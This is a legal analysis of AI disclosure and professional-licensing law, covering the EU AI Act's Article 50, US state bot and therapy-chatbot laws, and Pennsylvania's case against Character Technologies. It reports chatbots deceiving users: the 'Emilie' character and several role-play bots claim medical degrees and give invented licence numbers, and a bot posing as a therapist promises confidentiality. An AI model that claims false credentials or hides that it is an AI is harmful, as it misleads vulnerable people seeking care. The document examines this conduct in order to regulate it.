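Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. This duty applies even if nothing is being sold, the person has not asked and nobody intends to deceive them. The European Commission's *Article 50* lists two exceptions, for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime and for cases where the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

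The duty in Article 50(1) has applied since August 2, 2026. Reports of a delay to the AI Act caused some confusion because EU legislators had put the penalties for high-risk systems on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). They also gave generative systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. Neither decision changed the Article 50(1) duty, and chatbots already on the market had to comply on the same day as new ones.

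The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

A reply reviewed by a human falls outside the disclosure duty only if people have "properly reviewed and sent" it as the main parties to the conversation. The Commission adds that a business cannot avoid the duty just because a human might step in. When AI and human replies alternate in one conversation, the business must disclose which ones come from the AI.

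Article 50(1) applies to the provider, whereas the state laws mostly apply to the business that talks to the customer. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A clinic that buys a finished chatbot is normally only a deployer, and the seller has to build in the notice. A clinic that develops its own chatbot is the provider, as is a company that modifies another firm's system, for instance with new training data, and runs it under its own brand. A clinic that buys a chatbot and only renames it falls somewhere between these examples.

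Because the duty falls on the provider, a small clinic's clients can see a notice even if the clinic doesn't know the law. It is less clear who is responsible if a clinic switches the notice off. The Commission expects the provider to keep people informed for as long as its system is in service, whoever the deployer is. The clinic could still break general EU consumer law by doing so. Under that law, according to the guidelines, a trader may have to tell customers before they sign a contract that a service runs on AI, even where the AI is obvious.

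### What the obviousness exception leaves open

The provider first judges whether it is obvious to users that they are dealing with an AI, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The Commission therefore limits the exception for obvious AI to cases with "almost no doubt left" in an average user's mind. Its examples include coding assistants sold only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. A helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not qualify, because users may mistake its answers for a person's.

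The Commission takes the stricter view that a provider cannot use the exception at all if children, elderly people or people with disabilities can reach the system and would find it less obvious that they are dealing with AI. That describes nearly every chatbot open to the public, so the exception would rarely help anyone who sells to consumers. The article's wording probably does not require this. It refers to a fairly alert person, and a court might decide that the Commission has replaced that person with a more vulnerable one.

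A provider also has to work out when a bot stops or starts qualifying for the exception in Article 50(1). In the law of deception, a practice gradually becomes less misleading as it becomes widespread. The Commission resists applying that reasoning to Article 50(1). It argues that people who know chatbots exist do not necessarily recognise one when it writes to them, and that recognising them is becoming harder. Chatbots are in fact becoming both more familiar and harder to recognise. A clumsy bot might qualify for the exception in January but no longer qualify in June, when the provider gives it a better voice.

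Article 50(1) also covers AI agents that deal with outsiders. The Commission wants an agent that negotiates or makes bookings to disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for, even when the person it deals with represents a company. So in version E of the clinic, the AI caller should tell both facts to the insurance employee who mistakes it for a member of the clinic's staff. Maine's act would not help that employee, because it protects consumers. Utah's general rule applies only in connection with a consumer transaction, and even then the employee would have to ask whether the caller was an AI.

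### What makes a notice "clear and conspicuous"

The California, New Jersey and Maine laws use the words "clear" and "conspicuous" without defining them. California adds that the notice must be "reasonably designed to inform" the people who interact with the bot. Utah's statute uses "prominently" for the regulated occupations, and lets the state's consumer protection division make rules about which forms of disclosure are adequate. A business anywhere could consult the European guidelines for practical detail, although the EU's phrase is "clear and distinguishable".

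The Commission accepts a plain sentence such as "You are interacting with an AI system" at the start of a chat, a label at the top of an email, or a spoken statement at the start of a call. It rejects several popular substitutes if they stand alone:

- a disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions
- a general line such as "Services on this website use AI"
- the bare word "assistant", which could describe a person
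- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a tone or other sound without words

These requirements make sense because the notice is meant to tell clients when they are dealing with a bot. A statement that a website uses AI doesn't tell a client whether AI wrote a particular message, and a notice that says "LLMs" is unclear to clients who don't know the term.

These laws differ more in when the notice must appear than in how it must be worded. New Jersey requires it at the outset, and Maine sets no time. Utah's safe harbour protects businesses from enforcement if the AI clearly identifies itself both at the outset and "throughout the interaction". The Commission thinks one prominent notice is enough in most settings. It expects periodic reminders where the AI gives health advice or users may be in distress, and wants the AI to identify itself whenever someone asks or seems confused.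 A counselling line fits all of these descriptions. To meet the Commission's expectations, a clinic running one would be safest with a label that stays visible and a reminder when a client returns after a break.

### The six laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Who must disclose | When and how | Who enforces | Penalty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Intent to mislead about the bot and its message, to win a sale or vote | Person using the bot | Clear, conspicuous, reasonably designed to inform; no set time | Regulators; no private right to sue under the law itself | None of its own | Online platforms' service providers |
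| New Jersey bot law | Sale or advertisement of merchandise or real estate; election appeals | Person using the bot | At the outset, clearly and conspicuously | Attorney general | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 per offence | Online platforms' service providers |
| Maine chatbot act | A reasonable consumer may think the bot is human | Person using it in trade | Clearly and conspicuously; no set time | Attorney general; some buyers | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation | None listed |
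| Utah AI disclosure law | A clear question, or a high-risk exchange in a regulated occupation | The business; the individual professional | On request; for professionals, before writing or at the start of speech | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation | Safe harbour for AI that identifies itself throughout |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 2027) | AI materially influences a consequential decision | The deployer | Includes a plain-language notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Attorney general only | Up to $20,000 per violation | Decisions outside the listed fields |
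| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Any direct interaction with a person | The provider | By the first interaction, clearly and distinguishably | National market surveillance authorities and the EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Obvious AI; authorised crime detection |

The maximum European fine for a large company is the higher of the two figures, but for a small or medium-sized company it is the lower. A provider with a turnover of €2 million would face a maximum of €60,000.

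A business can violate Maine's act without intending to, but the state must prove that the conduct was intentional to get a civil penalty. Under the Maine Legislature's *Injunction; procedures*, the state can get a court order to stop the practice, and restitution for people who lost money, without proving intent. Intent is probably still easier to prove in Maine than in California, since showing that a business deliberately ran a chatbot without a notice is easier than showing that it meant to deceive people about what the bot told them.

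Most of these laws give the person talking to the bot little recourse beyond complaining. California's bot law creates no private claim, though Mondaq expected plaintiffs to try suing under the state's unfair competition law. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the law. The Maine Legislature's *Private remedies* allows a buyer who has lost money or property to sue, so a client who paid for counselling and got software might be able to recover the fee, but a client who was only upset could not sue. In the EU, anyone can complain to the authorities, even if they never used the system.

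### Companion chatbots

People talk to companion chatbots for friendship, romance or comfort, and they normally know that they are talking to software. Legislators worry that users will become dependent on the software or confide suicidal thoughts to it, so a single notice at the start is not enough for their purpose. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and reminders every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Both laws also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Washington enacted a companion chatbot law in 2026, and one of New Jersey's March bills also concerns companion chatbots.

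California's disclosure test is stricter for companion bots than for sales bots, because SB 243 does not require intent to mislead. It also allows injured users to sue. The law exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. A clinic would say that its message line is customer service, though a client who writes to Anna every night for two months might disagree.

Utah's separate law on mental health chatbots is closer to the clinic's case. The supplier must ensure that the chatbot tells users it is AI and not a human before they can use it, according to Counsel Stack's *Disclosure requirements*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) adds that the chatbot may not advertise a product during a conversation unless it clearly identifies the advertisement. Because the supplier may be a company, the duty to disclose covers much of what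 Utah's rule for individual professionals leaves out.

### The clinic in four places

In version A, where a therapist reads and sends every reply, none of the four sets of rules requires a notice, because the client is dealing with a human who uses a tool.

In version B, AI writes and sends the replies and a therapist checks a sample later. California's bot law probably does not apply, because the clinic hasn't claimed that a person is writing and isn't using the replies to sell anything. A separate California law on AI-written patient messages, which falls under clinicians' duties to patients, may still require a notice. Maine's attorney general would have a good case, because a client who has met the therapist and writes to the clinic may well believe that the therapist is answering. In Utah, a message about moving an appointment requires no notice unless the client asks whether AI is replying,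 but the therapist has to give notice before an exchange that includes advice about a panic attack. In the EU, the clinic's system needs the notice for both messages, because AI sends the replies before the therapist has reviewed any of them.

Signing the messages "Anna", as in version C, makes the breach in Maine plain but changes little in California. The name is some evidence that the clinic wanted to hide the machine, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the clinic meant to deceive clients about what Anna told them in order to win a sale. If Anna gives sound advice and sells nothing, the clinic does not violate California's bot law. If Anna recommends a package of extra sessions and invents a story about how it helped her, the clinic faces a much greater risk of liability, provided someone planned the deception.

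In Utah, Anna breaks the general rule the first time a client asks whether she is real and she says yes. Until then, the clinic might argue that no individual professional is providing the service. The mental health chatbot law probably defeats that argument because it puts a duty on the clinic as the supplier. In the EU, version C is unlawful from Anna's first message, and her human first name makes it even harder to argue that clients are obviously talking to an AI.

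The bot laws are badly suited to the worst conduct, version D, in which Anna also falsely claims to hold a counsellor's licence. In California, the claim supplies the deception about content that version C lacked, but only if the clinic arranged it. If the AI made up the licence, the clinic again lacks the required intent. Maine's act and Article 50(1) treat version D the same as version C. The clinic can meet the notice requirement in both places by adding a line at the top of the thread saying that Anna is an AI, even if Anna calls herself licensed in the next message. Only Utah's disclosure statute covers the false licence, because it requires a professional who provides services through generative AI to "comply with all requirements of the regulated occupation". Elsewhere, the false licence falls under deception law and the licensing rules.

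## Licensing: claiming to be a professional and doing a professional's work

State licensing laws, which long predate chatbots, contain two offences that people often confuse. Holding out means presenting oneself, by title or otherwise, as authorised to practise a regulated occupation. Unlicensed practice means doing the occupation's work without a licence, whatever one calls oneself. An unlicensed person who puts "Dr Lee, psychiatrist" on a door but never sees a patient has held out. Someone who admits to having no training but regularly treats people's depression for money has not held out, but may still be practising without a licence.

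An AI that says it is unlicensed software isn't holding itself out as a professional. If it then diagnoses the user, however, that disclosure is no defence to unlicensed practice, because the offence lies in doing the work, and patients can't waive it by agreeing to the treatment. The ban on holding out protects the patient's choice, while the ban on unlicensed practice removes the option of unlicensed care, on the theory that patients can't judge the care they would be choosing. Telling them that a machine is answering doesn't enable them to judge whether the answer is good.

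### Pennsylvania's petition against Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a website and app where people create AI characters and chat with them. Users have made more than eighteen million characters. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine asked a state court to stop the company from practising medicine. The central facts in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) come from one investigator's visit to the site.

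The investigator opened a free account in Harrisburg, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether Emilie could do the assessment, to see if medication might help. Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

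Emilie also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in the UK. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too and gave the number PS306189. The state has no such medical licence. By April 17, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times. The board did not define an interaction, so this figure does not show how many people thought they were talking to a psychiatrist.

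The board relied on two sections of the state's Medical Practice Act. Section 422.38 makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or offer to, without a valid licence. Section 422.10 lists the conduct that counts as unauthorised practice. The law firm Cooley (2026) divides this conduct into four kinds: practising medicine, purporting to practise it, claiming authority to practise through a title, and claiming that authority in any other way. Pennsylvania therefore treats holding out as unauthorised practice, so a company can break the act without treating anybody.

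The petition depends mostly on holding out. The board argued that using the title of psychiatrist and giving a false licence number were each unauthorised practice. It did not separately argue that discussing the investigator's low mood amounted to practising medicine. That makes the case easier to win but narrower. If the court accepted only these arguments, Character Technologies could comply by stopping its characters from claiming licences and titles, and a character could still talk to people about depression as a "wellness friend".

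Under section 422.38, the board does not need to show that anyone was injured. This matters here because its witness is an investigator who presumably never believed that Emilie was a doctor. A patient who sued for malpractice on the same facts would have no harm to show. The board seeks only an order to stop, not damages, as Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) notes. But if the court finds unlawful practice, the act says the court "shall" forbid it.

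Pennsylvania had been looking for such a case. In February 2026 its Department of State set up a task force of twelve employees and a channel for complaints about unlicensed practice by chatbots. By May it had received 18 complaints, according to *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026). Earlier, in June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) sent the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state a complaint about therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio.

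### Who is speaking when Emilie speaks

Character Technologies says that users create its characters. If that is true of Emilie, the company did not write her profile. The board accused the company of "allowing" a character to hold itself out as a doctor, but section 422.10 forbids people to engage in the listed conduct and does not mention allowing others to. So the board needs the court to treat Emilie's words as the company's own. The company's corporate status is a smaller obstacle, because Pennsylvania's general rules for reading statutes count corporations as persons.

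The best argument for the company is that it resembles a theatre, which doesn't practise medicine when an actor plays a surgeon. The best argument for the board starts from the licence number, PS306189, which the company's language model generated in reply to a direct question. A user may have typed "Doctor of psychiatry" but is very unlikely to have typed that number. McDermott's *Character flaw* suggests that the state is holding the company to account for the design of its platform, including how well it monitors what characters say.

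Who wrote what also affects a defence under Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Cohen, a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, predicted that the company would use this defence. The statute seems to fit the profile fairly well but the licence number poorly, because the company's own system produced the number. The company could also raise a free-speech defence, since it can describe its characters as fiction.

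A company spokesperson responded by telling Bloomberg Law that "prominent disclaimers in every chat" remind users that a character isn't a real person and that they shouldn't rely on characters for professional advice. The law firm Dechert describes the resulting argument that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

The disclaimers would be a good answer to a lawsuit over bad advice, but the Medical Practice Act applies whether or not anyone relied on what was said. They still matter under the Act, because whether someone is holding themselves out as a professional depends on how their words come across. But the investigator asked a specific, sensible question and got a specific false answer. A general banner about fiction is a weak defence against that, especially when the answer includes a number that looks checkable. Cooley adds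 that a company's disclaimers may even help to prove that it knew the law.

The company has a fair chance if the case rests only on the title "Doctor of psychiatry", because someone who picks a character from a list that also includes cartoon figures may well take the title as part of the fiction. The board has the better case on the licence number.

### What the bankruptcy changes

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against the debtor. Federal law makes an exception for a government enforcing its regulatory powers, as long as it isn't trying to collect money. Pennsylvania asked only for an order to stop, so its case probably fits the exception and can continue. No ruling on the petition had been reported as of early December 2026.

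The sale of the business is a bigger problem for the state. On December 2 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the consumer platform, including its AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. The platform is to keep running, but once the sale closes, an order against Character Technologies would bind a company that no longer operates Emilie. The board might then have to bring the new owner into the case.

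Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what conditions they would want any buyer to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that these included removing characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The notice reserved the states' right to object but was not binding. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the standard sale contract offered to bidders in November contained none of the states' nine conditions. The court could still add conditions when it approves the sale.

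Character.AI's bankruptcy also shows why it matters when a bot claims to be a professional. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which a Character.AI bot posing as a therapist promised the user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A licensed therapist has a legal duty to keep such a promise. When Jones wrote, users' private conversations were among the assets for sale.

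### Spotlight PA's test of other chatbots

A month after the petition, the news organisation Spotlight PA checked whether other chatbots behaved like Emilie (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). A reporter tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. On each, the reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description that would produce one, then listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when asked. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

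Some of the five results are more damning than others. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" was already available to any user and had more than 37,000 "connectors". It suggested depression, claimed five years of practice and gave its licence number as "12345". Replika's character first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a false number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who has just told a chatbot to be a doctor is hardly being deceived, though a confused or very lonely person might forget having done so.

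Kindroid explained that its model "produces plausible-sounding output that matches the role", much as it would invent a patient's history, and that the model cannot look anything up in the medical board's registry. The explanation is surely accurate, but its legal value is doubtful, since a human impostor also invents a licence number to match a role. The behaviour of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also weakens any suggestion that a developer can't prevent such inventions.

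Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she wasn't convinced disclaimers get through to users. This is an expert's impression, and the test did not measure what users believe.

### Laws written for AI that uses professional titles

Pennsylvania had to stretch a law about people to cover a language model. Several legislatures have tried to remove the need for stretching.

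California reserves certain titles and phrases for licensed health professionals. AB 489, in force since January 2026, lets the state's licensing boards enforce those restrictions against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the terms in its advertising or "functionality". It also bans words implying that a licensed human is providing the care when none is, and each use is a separate violation. In California, the dispute over who is speaking when Emilie speaks would mostly disappear, because a chatbot's writing is plainly part of its functionality and the law names the developer and the deployer as responsible. AB 489 covers only health care, so it would not apply to a chatbot that posed as a lawyer. It also lets a chatbot discuss symptoms as long as it does not claim or imply that it has a licence.

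Tennessee's SB 1580, passed in 2026, is narrower. It forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing it as a qualified mental health professional. Delaware went further that year with a law that, Cooley reports, bars any "nonhuman entity" from practising medicine or using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse". A hospital that openly introduces its "AI nurse" could break such a law without deceiving anyone. The legislature is then protecting the title itself, perhaps because it thinks patients pay more attention to the word "nurse" than to "AI".

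New York's proposed S7263 covers doing a professional's work as well as claiming the title. It would make a chatbot's operator liable for responses that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave them. Dechert reports that the state Senate passed an amended version on May 26, 2026, sending it to the Assembly. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties, and the amended bill no longer lets users sue. Operators could not escape liability "by notifying consumers that they are interacting with a non-human chatbot system". A law firm whose chatbot disclosed in every message that it was an AI could therefore still face penalties if the chatbot advised someone on their eviction.

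### Software that practises law

Courts have spent decades working out how to distinguish legal information from legal advice. Anyone may explain what an eviction notice is, but in most states only a lawyer may tell a particular tenant how to answer one. A book counts as information because every reader gets the same text. A chatbot, however, asks about the lease, the rent and the date on the notice, and then writes an answer for that tenant.

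Escher and colleagues recount that in 1999 a federal district court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for making wills and similar documents, amounted to practising law. The Texas legislature responded by excluding software from the definition of legal practice if it carries a clear disclaimer that it is no substitute for a lawyer. Few states have updated their rules on unauthorised legal practice specifically for chatbots. The FTC's case against DoNotPay concerned the company's advertising claims.

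Escher and colleagues also measured how often chatbots give legal help that only lawyers may give. They collected 65 court decisions on nonlawyers who had given legal help in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They rewrote each case as a first-person account by the client and added three requests, each designed to elicit something the court had reserved for lawyers, such as drafting a pleading. They ran each conversation three times on 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, and named the user's state in half of the conversations. Another language model then marked the 26,910 responses against a rubric drawn from each court's reasoning.

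In 58.4% of the responses, the chatbot did what the court had reserved for lawyers. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's models averaged 76.1%. Newer models gave legal advice more often than older ones. Nearly all the models gave it more often when they knew which state the user lived in, perhaps because the extra detail made it easier to give a specific answer.

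Company policy seems to be part of the reason. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its chatbot to choose the response that least resembled specific legal advice. In the 2026 version, the company compares the chatbot to a friend who has a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave legal advice at a rate 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. Fable 5 is also a much more capable model, so the comparison only suggests that the policy change had an effect.

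The evidence on referrals is weaker. Chatbots suggested a lawyer or legal aid in 81% of responses, but did so firmly in only 61.5%. Newer models seemed to refer users less often, but the trend was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.077). The drop within a conversation was much clearer, with referrals falling from the first answer to the second in 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 percentage points. A warning given only at the start may be far up the screen by the time the user gets the advice they act on.

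These figures don't show how often ordinary users get legal advice, since every request in the test asked for it. The automated marking was also imperfect. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it scored about 0.6 against each of two human markers, who scored 0.78 against each other. The most important assumption is that the rules for human nonlawyers apply to software, which OpenAI disputes in *Nippon Life* by calling ChatGPT a tool. OpenAI is a legal person even if ChatGPT isn't, which in principle answers that argument. A court would then have to decide whether a company practises law by supplying a system that drafts a stranger's court filings.

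The audit argues that authorities should use the unauthorised-practice rules against chatbots. Reformers reply that many people with legal problems can't afford a lawyer, so without a chatbot they would often have no help at all. The audit can't settle this because it did not compare using a chatbot with having no help. It does show that every model tested would break the existing rules if they were applied strictly.

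### Suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

ChatGPT did not claim a medical licence in Spotlight PA's test, and its users know that it is software. People who sue over its advice therefore have little basis for alleging that it claimed to be a professional, and must instead argue that it did a professional's work. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a suit alleging that OpenAI's chatbot broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health problems. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports another, in which the pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

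Private plaintiffs face a harder task than Pennsylvania's medical board because they generally have to prove that they were injured and that the advice caused the injury. The pastor, for example, would have to persuade a court that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

Florida's attorney general avoided the licensing question. McDermott reports that the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026 under consumer protection law, alleging that the company's promotion made people think ChatGPT could diagnose medical conditions. The claim is closer to the FTC's cases about exaggerated abilities than to Pennsylvania's petition.

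### States that ban AI therapy

Some legislatures have banned AI therapy chatbots even when they disclose that they are AI. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. That count is slightly too high. Tennessee's SB 1580, at least, targets what companies say about their AI, so a chatbot that comforts people without claiming professional standing may be able to operate there. In Maine, posting the notice required by the state's bot disclosure act would not protect a clinic from the therapy ban.

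Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, is the clearest model of a real ban. It forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals face limits of their own. They may not let AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
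- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

The second item, therapeutic communication, has the widest reach because it includes comforting people. In Illinois, for example, only a human may tell an anxious client "that sounds really hard, I'm here."

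A therapist may still use AI out of the client's sight for the administrative and supplementary support described earlier. Supplementary support includes looking for trends in anonymised data and compiling a list of local support groups. If the therapist records or transcribes sessions and uses AI for supplementary support, the therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the client must then agree in writing. The client can withdraw that agreement. Clicking "accept" on general terms of use that mention AI does not count as agreement, nor does closing a pop-up window.

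The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A company can try to fit the last exemption by calling its product a wellness companion. The state would then have to show that the product amounts to therapy despite the label, and ordinary comfort is hard to distinguish from treatment. The act is easier to enforce against clinics, because they openly offer therapy.

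The act is less clear about version A of the clinic, in which a therapist drafts replies with AI and reads each one before sending it. The AI does not interact with the client directly, and the therapist approves every recommendation. But the act permits AI only for support work that involves no therapeutic communication, and drafting a consoling message looks a lot like therapeutic communication. A cautious therapist in Illinois would use AI to draft the message about Thursday's appointment but not the one about the panic attack.

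### Utah's alternative

Unlike Illinois, Utah lets suppliers offer mental health chatbots on certain conditions. Its 2025 law covers chatbots that use generative AI for conversations like those a client would have with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. The supplier must give the first notice and follow the limits on advertising described earlier, and must repeat the notice if the user asks or returns after more than seven days. The law also restricts the sale and sharing of users' health information.

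Utah also gives a supplier a legal defence if it files a written safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy must cover matters such as testing, the involvement of licensed therapists in development, and the response to users at risk of physical harm. The state has made agreements with individual companies too. Cooley describes one that gives ElizaChat, a mental health chat app, regulatory flexibility in exchange for operating under agreed terms.

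The two laws are based on different views of the danger. Utah's notice deals with most of the problem if clients are harmed mainly because they don't know a machine is answering. But if the harm comes from bad care, the notice shifts responsibility to the client, who is least able to bear it. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to weigh the limits of language models before typing. Illinois's rule also has the advantage that an inspector can apply it without judging the quality of thousands of transcripts.

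One argument for Utah's approach is that banning therapy chatbots doesn't produce any therapists, and someone who can't afford one may turn to a general chatbot that isn't subject to Utah's conditions. A ban also writes a judgement about today's systems into law, while the systems keep changing. Licensed professionals benefit from keeping competitors out, so the evidence of harm deserves a close look whenever they support a ban. A legislature that allows supervised use will at least learn something about how well it works.

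Utah's approach makes most sense for a stand-alone app whose users knowingly chose software, and Illinois's for a clinic, whose clients came for a human professional and whose therapists are available to answer. A clinic that replaces its therapists with a chatbot saves money but doesn't reach anyone who was going without care. Utah's law treats both businesses alike, which is its weakness.

### Versions C and D of the clinic

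The false claim to a licence in version D is holding out, which is unlawful in practically any state that licenses counsellors. The clinic is in a worse position than Character Technologies because it can't call Anna fiction that a user made up, and it chose to use Anna with its own clients. The clinic also can't rely on its therapists' licences, since a licence belongs to the person who earned it. California's AB 489 would cover the false licence through the chatbot's "functionality" even if the AI made up the claim.

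A notice that says "Anna is an AI" does not fix version D if Anna still claims to be licensed. Some clients would reasonably conclude that the state now licenses software, or that a licensed counsellor stands behind each reply. To stop holding Anna out as licensed, the clinic has to remove the claim as well as disclose that Anna is an AI.

Version C is closer, because Anna claims no licence and signs with only a first name, which isn't a protected title. A Pennsylvania-style petition based on holding out would therefore probably fail. The clinic would face more risk in California, where AB 489 forbids implying that a licensed person is giving the advice. A heading such as "your counselling team" above Anna's messages may imply that.

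The more serious charge against version C is unlicensed practice, and it depends on what Anna writes. Moving an appointment is clerical work, but talking a client through a panic attack with suggestions fitted to their history is counsellors' work, and here no licensed person does it. In a state with no special law on AI therapy, a licensing board would have a good argument that this is unlicensed practice, though no court has yet settled whether a clinic practises counselling through software. The therapists would also be at risk, because many states discipline professionals who help others practise without a licence.

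In Illinois, Version C is unlawful as soon as Anna comforts someone, even if the clinic discloses that Anna is an AI. In Utah, the clinic could keep using Anna if it posted the required notices, protected clients' health information and stopped Anna from passing as a person.

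## What a professional must tell the client or patient

In versions A and B of the clinic, a licensed therapist is still responsible for the client's care. Licensing law offers the client little, because the AI isn't presented as a counsellor. The client's complaint is that the therapist didn't disclose using AI. A professional's duty to disclose depends first on the law of their profession, which means informed consent for doctors and a duty to communicate for lawyers. In a few places, a newer statute requires notice regardless of the older rules.

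### Informed consent and its two standards

A doctor who operates competently can still owe damages for failing to explain the operation first. American courts began to recognise this liability in the early 1960s. According to *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020), a patient must prove that the doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the law required them to disclose, that the risk then came about, and that the patient, or a prudent person in the patient's position, would probably have refused the treatment if they had known. An emergency can excuse a doctor for not disclosing a risk.

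States split roughly evenly over how much a doctor has to disclose. Under the physician-based standard, which the Kansas Supreme Court adopted in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same circumstances. Under the patient-based standard, they must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), about a young man who wasn't told before back surgery that it carried a risk of paralysis. The D.C. Circuit held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably give it weight in deciding whether to have the treatment.

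The patient-based standard offers limited help to someone who objects to AI, though it looks more promising than the physician-based standard because patients may care about software that doctors rarely mention. Most courts applying it look only at the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, and the risks and benefits of each, not at the software a doctor consulted. Some states also confine the doctrine to surgery and other invasive procedures, so it would not apply to counselling.

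### Cohen's argument against a general duty

Cohen imagines a doctor who recommends surgery for prostate cancer and carefully explains its risks, but does not mention that she reached the recommendation using a machine-learning system that analysed the patient's age, tumour size and records. Cohen concludes that she would probably not be liable. Doctors' recommendations have always drawn on many sources, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients. The law has never required doctors to list these, and most patients would find it odd if they did. If AI is one more source, a doctor need not disclose it under either standard.

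One argument for requiring disclosure is that a doctor can explain why she trusts a journal article but often cannot explain how a machine-learning system reached its answer. Cohen illustrates this with a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, which any reasonable patient would want to know. He replies that doctors recommend aspirin without telling patients that they can't explain how it works. Doctors have good reason to think aspirin works, unlike the toy, and they can have equally good reason to trust a well-tested AI system. On this reasoning, a doctor might have to disclose that she relied on a tool nobody had properly tested. Cohen doubts that consent law is the right way to keep such tools out of clinics, because a regulator could require the tests.

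The argument depends on the doctor still doing the reasoning. Cohen accepts that a claim becomes more plausible when the AI has an outsized role in the final decision, when nobody can explain its output, or when a hospital uses it to cut costs, but is unsure that a court would agree even then. Cohen was also writing about systems that advise doctors, whereas the clinic's AI writes to clients. In counselling, the words are much of the treatment, so a drafted reply is harder to describe as background reading.

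### Money, inexperience and a direct question

Older cases give patients two ways to answer Cohen, the first of which concerns money. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without disclosing a plan to develop a commercial cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal economic or research interests that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect their judgement. A clinic that uses AI replies to halve its therapists' hours has such an interest. Cohen finds the comparison with *Moore* weak when a tool exists to improve care, and notes that courts gave only limited support to similar claims about doctors' incentives to cut costs.

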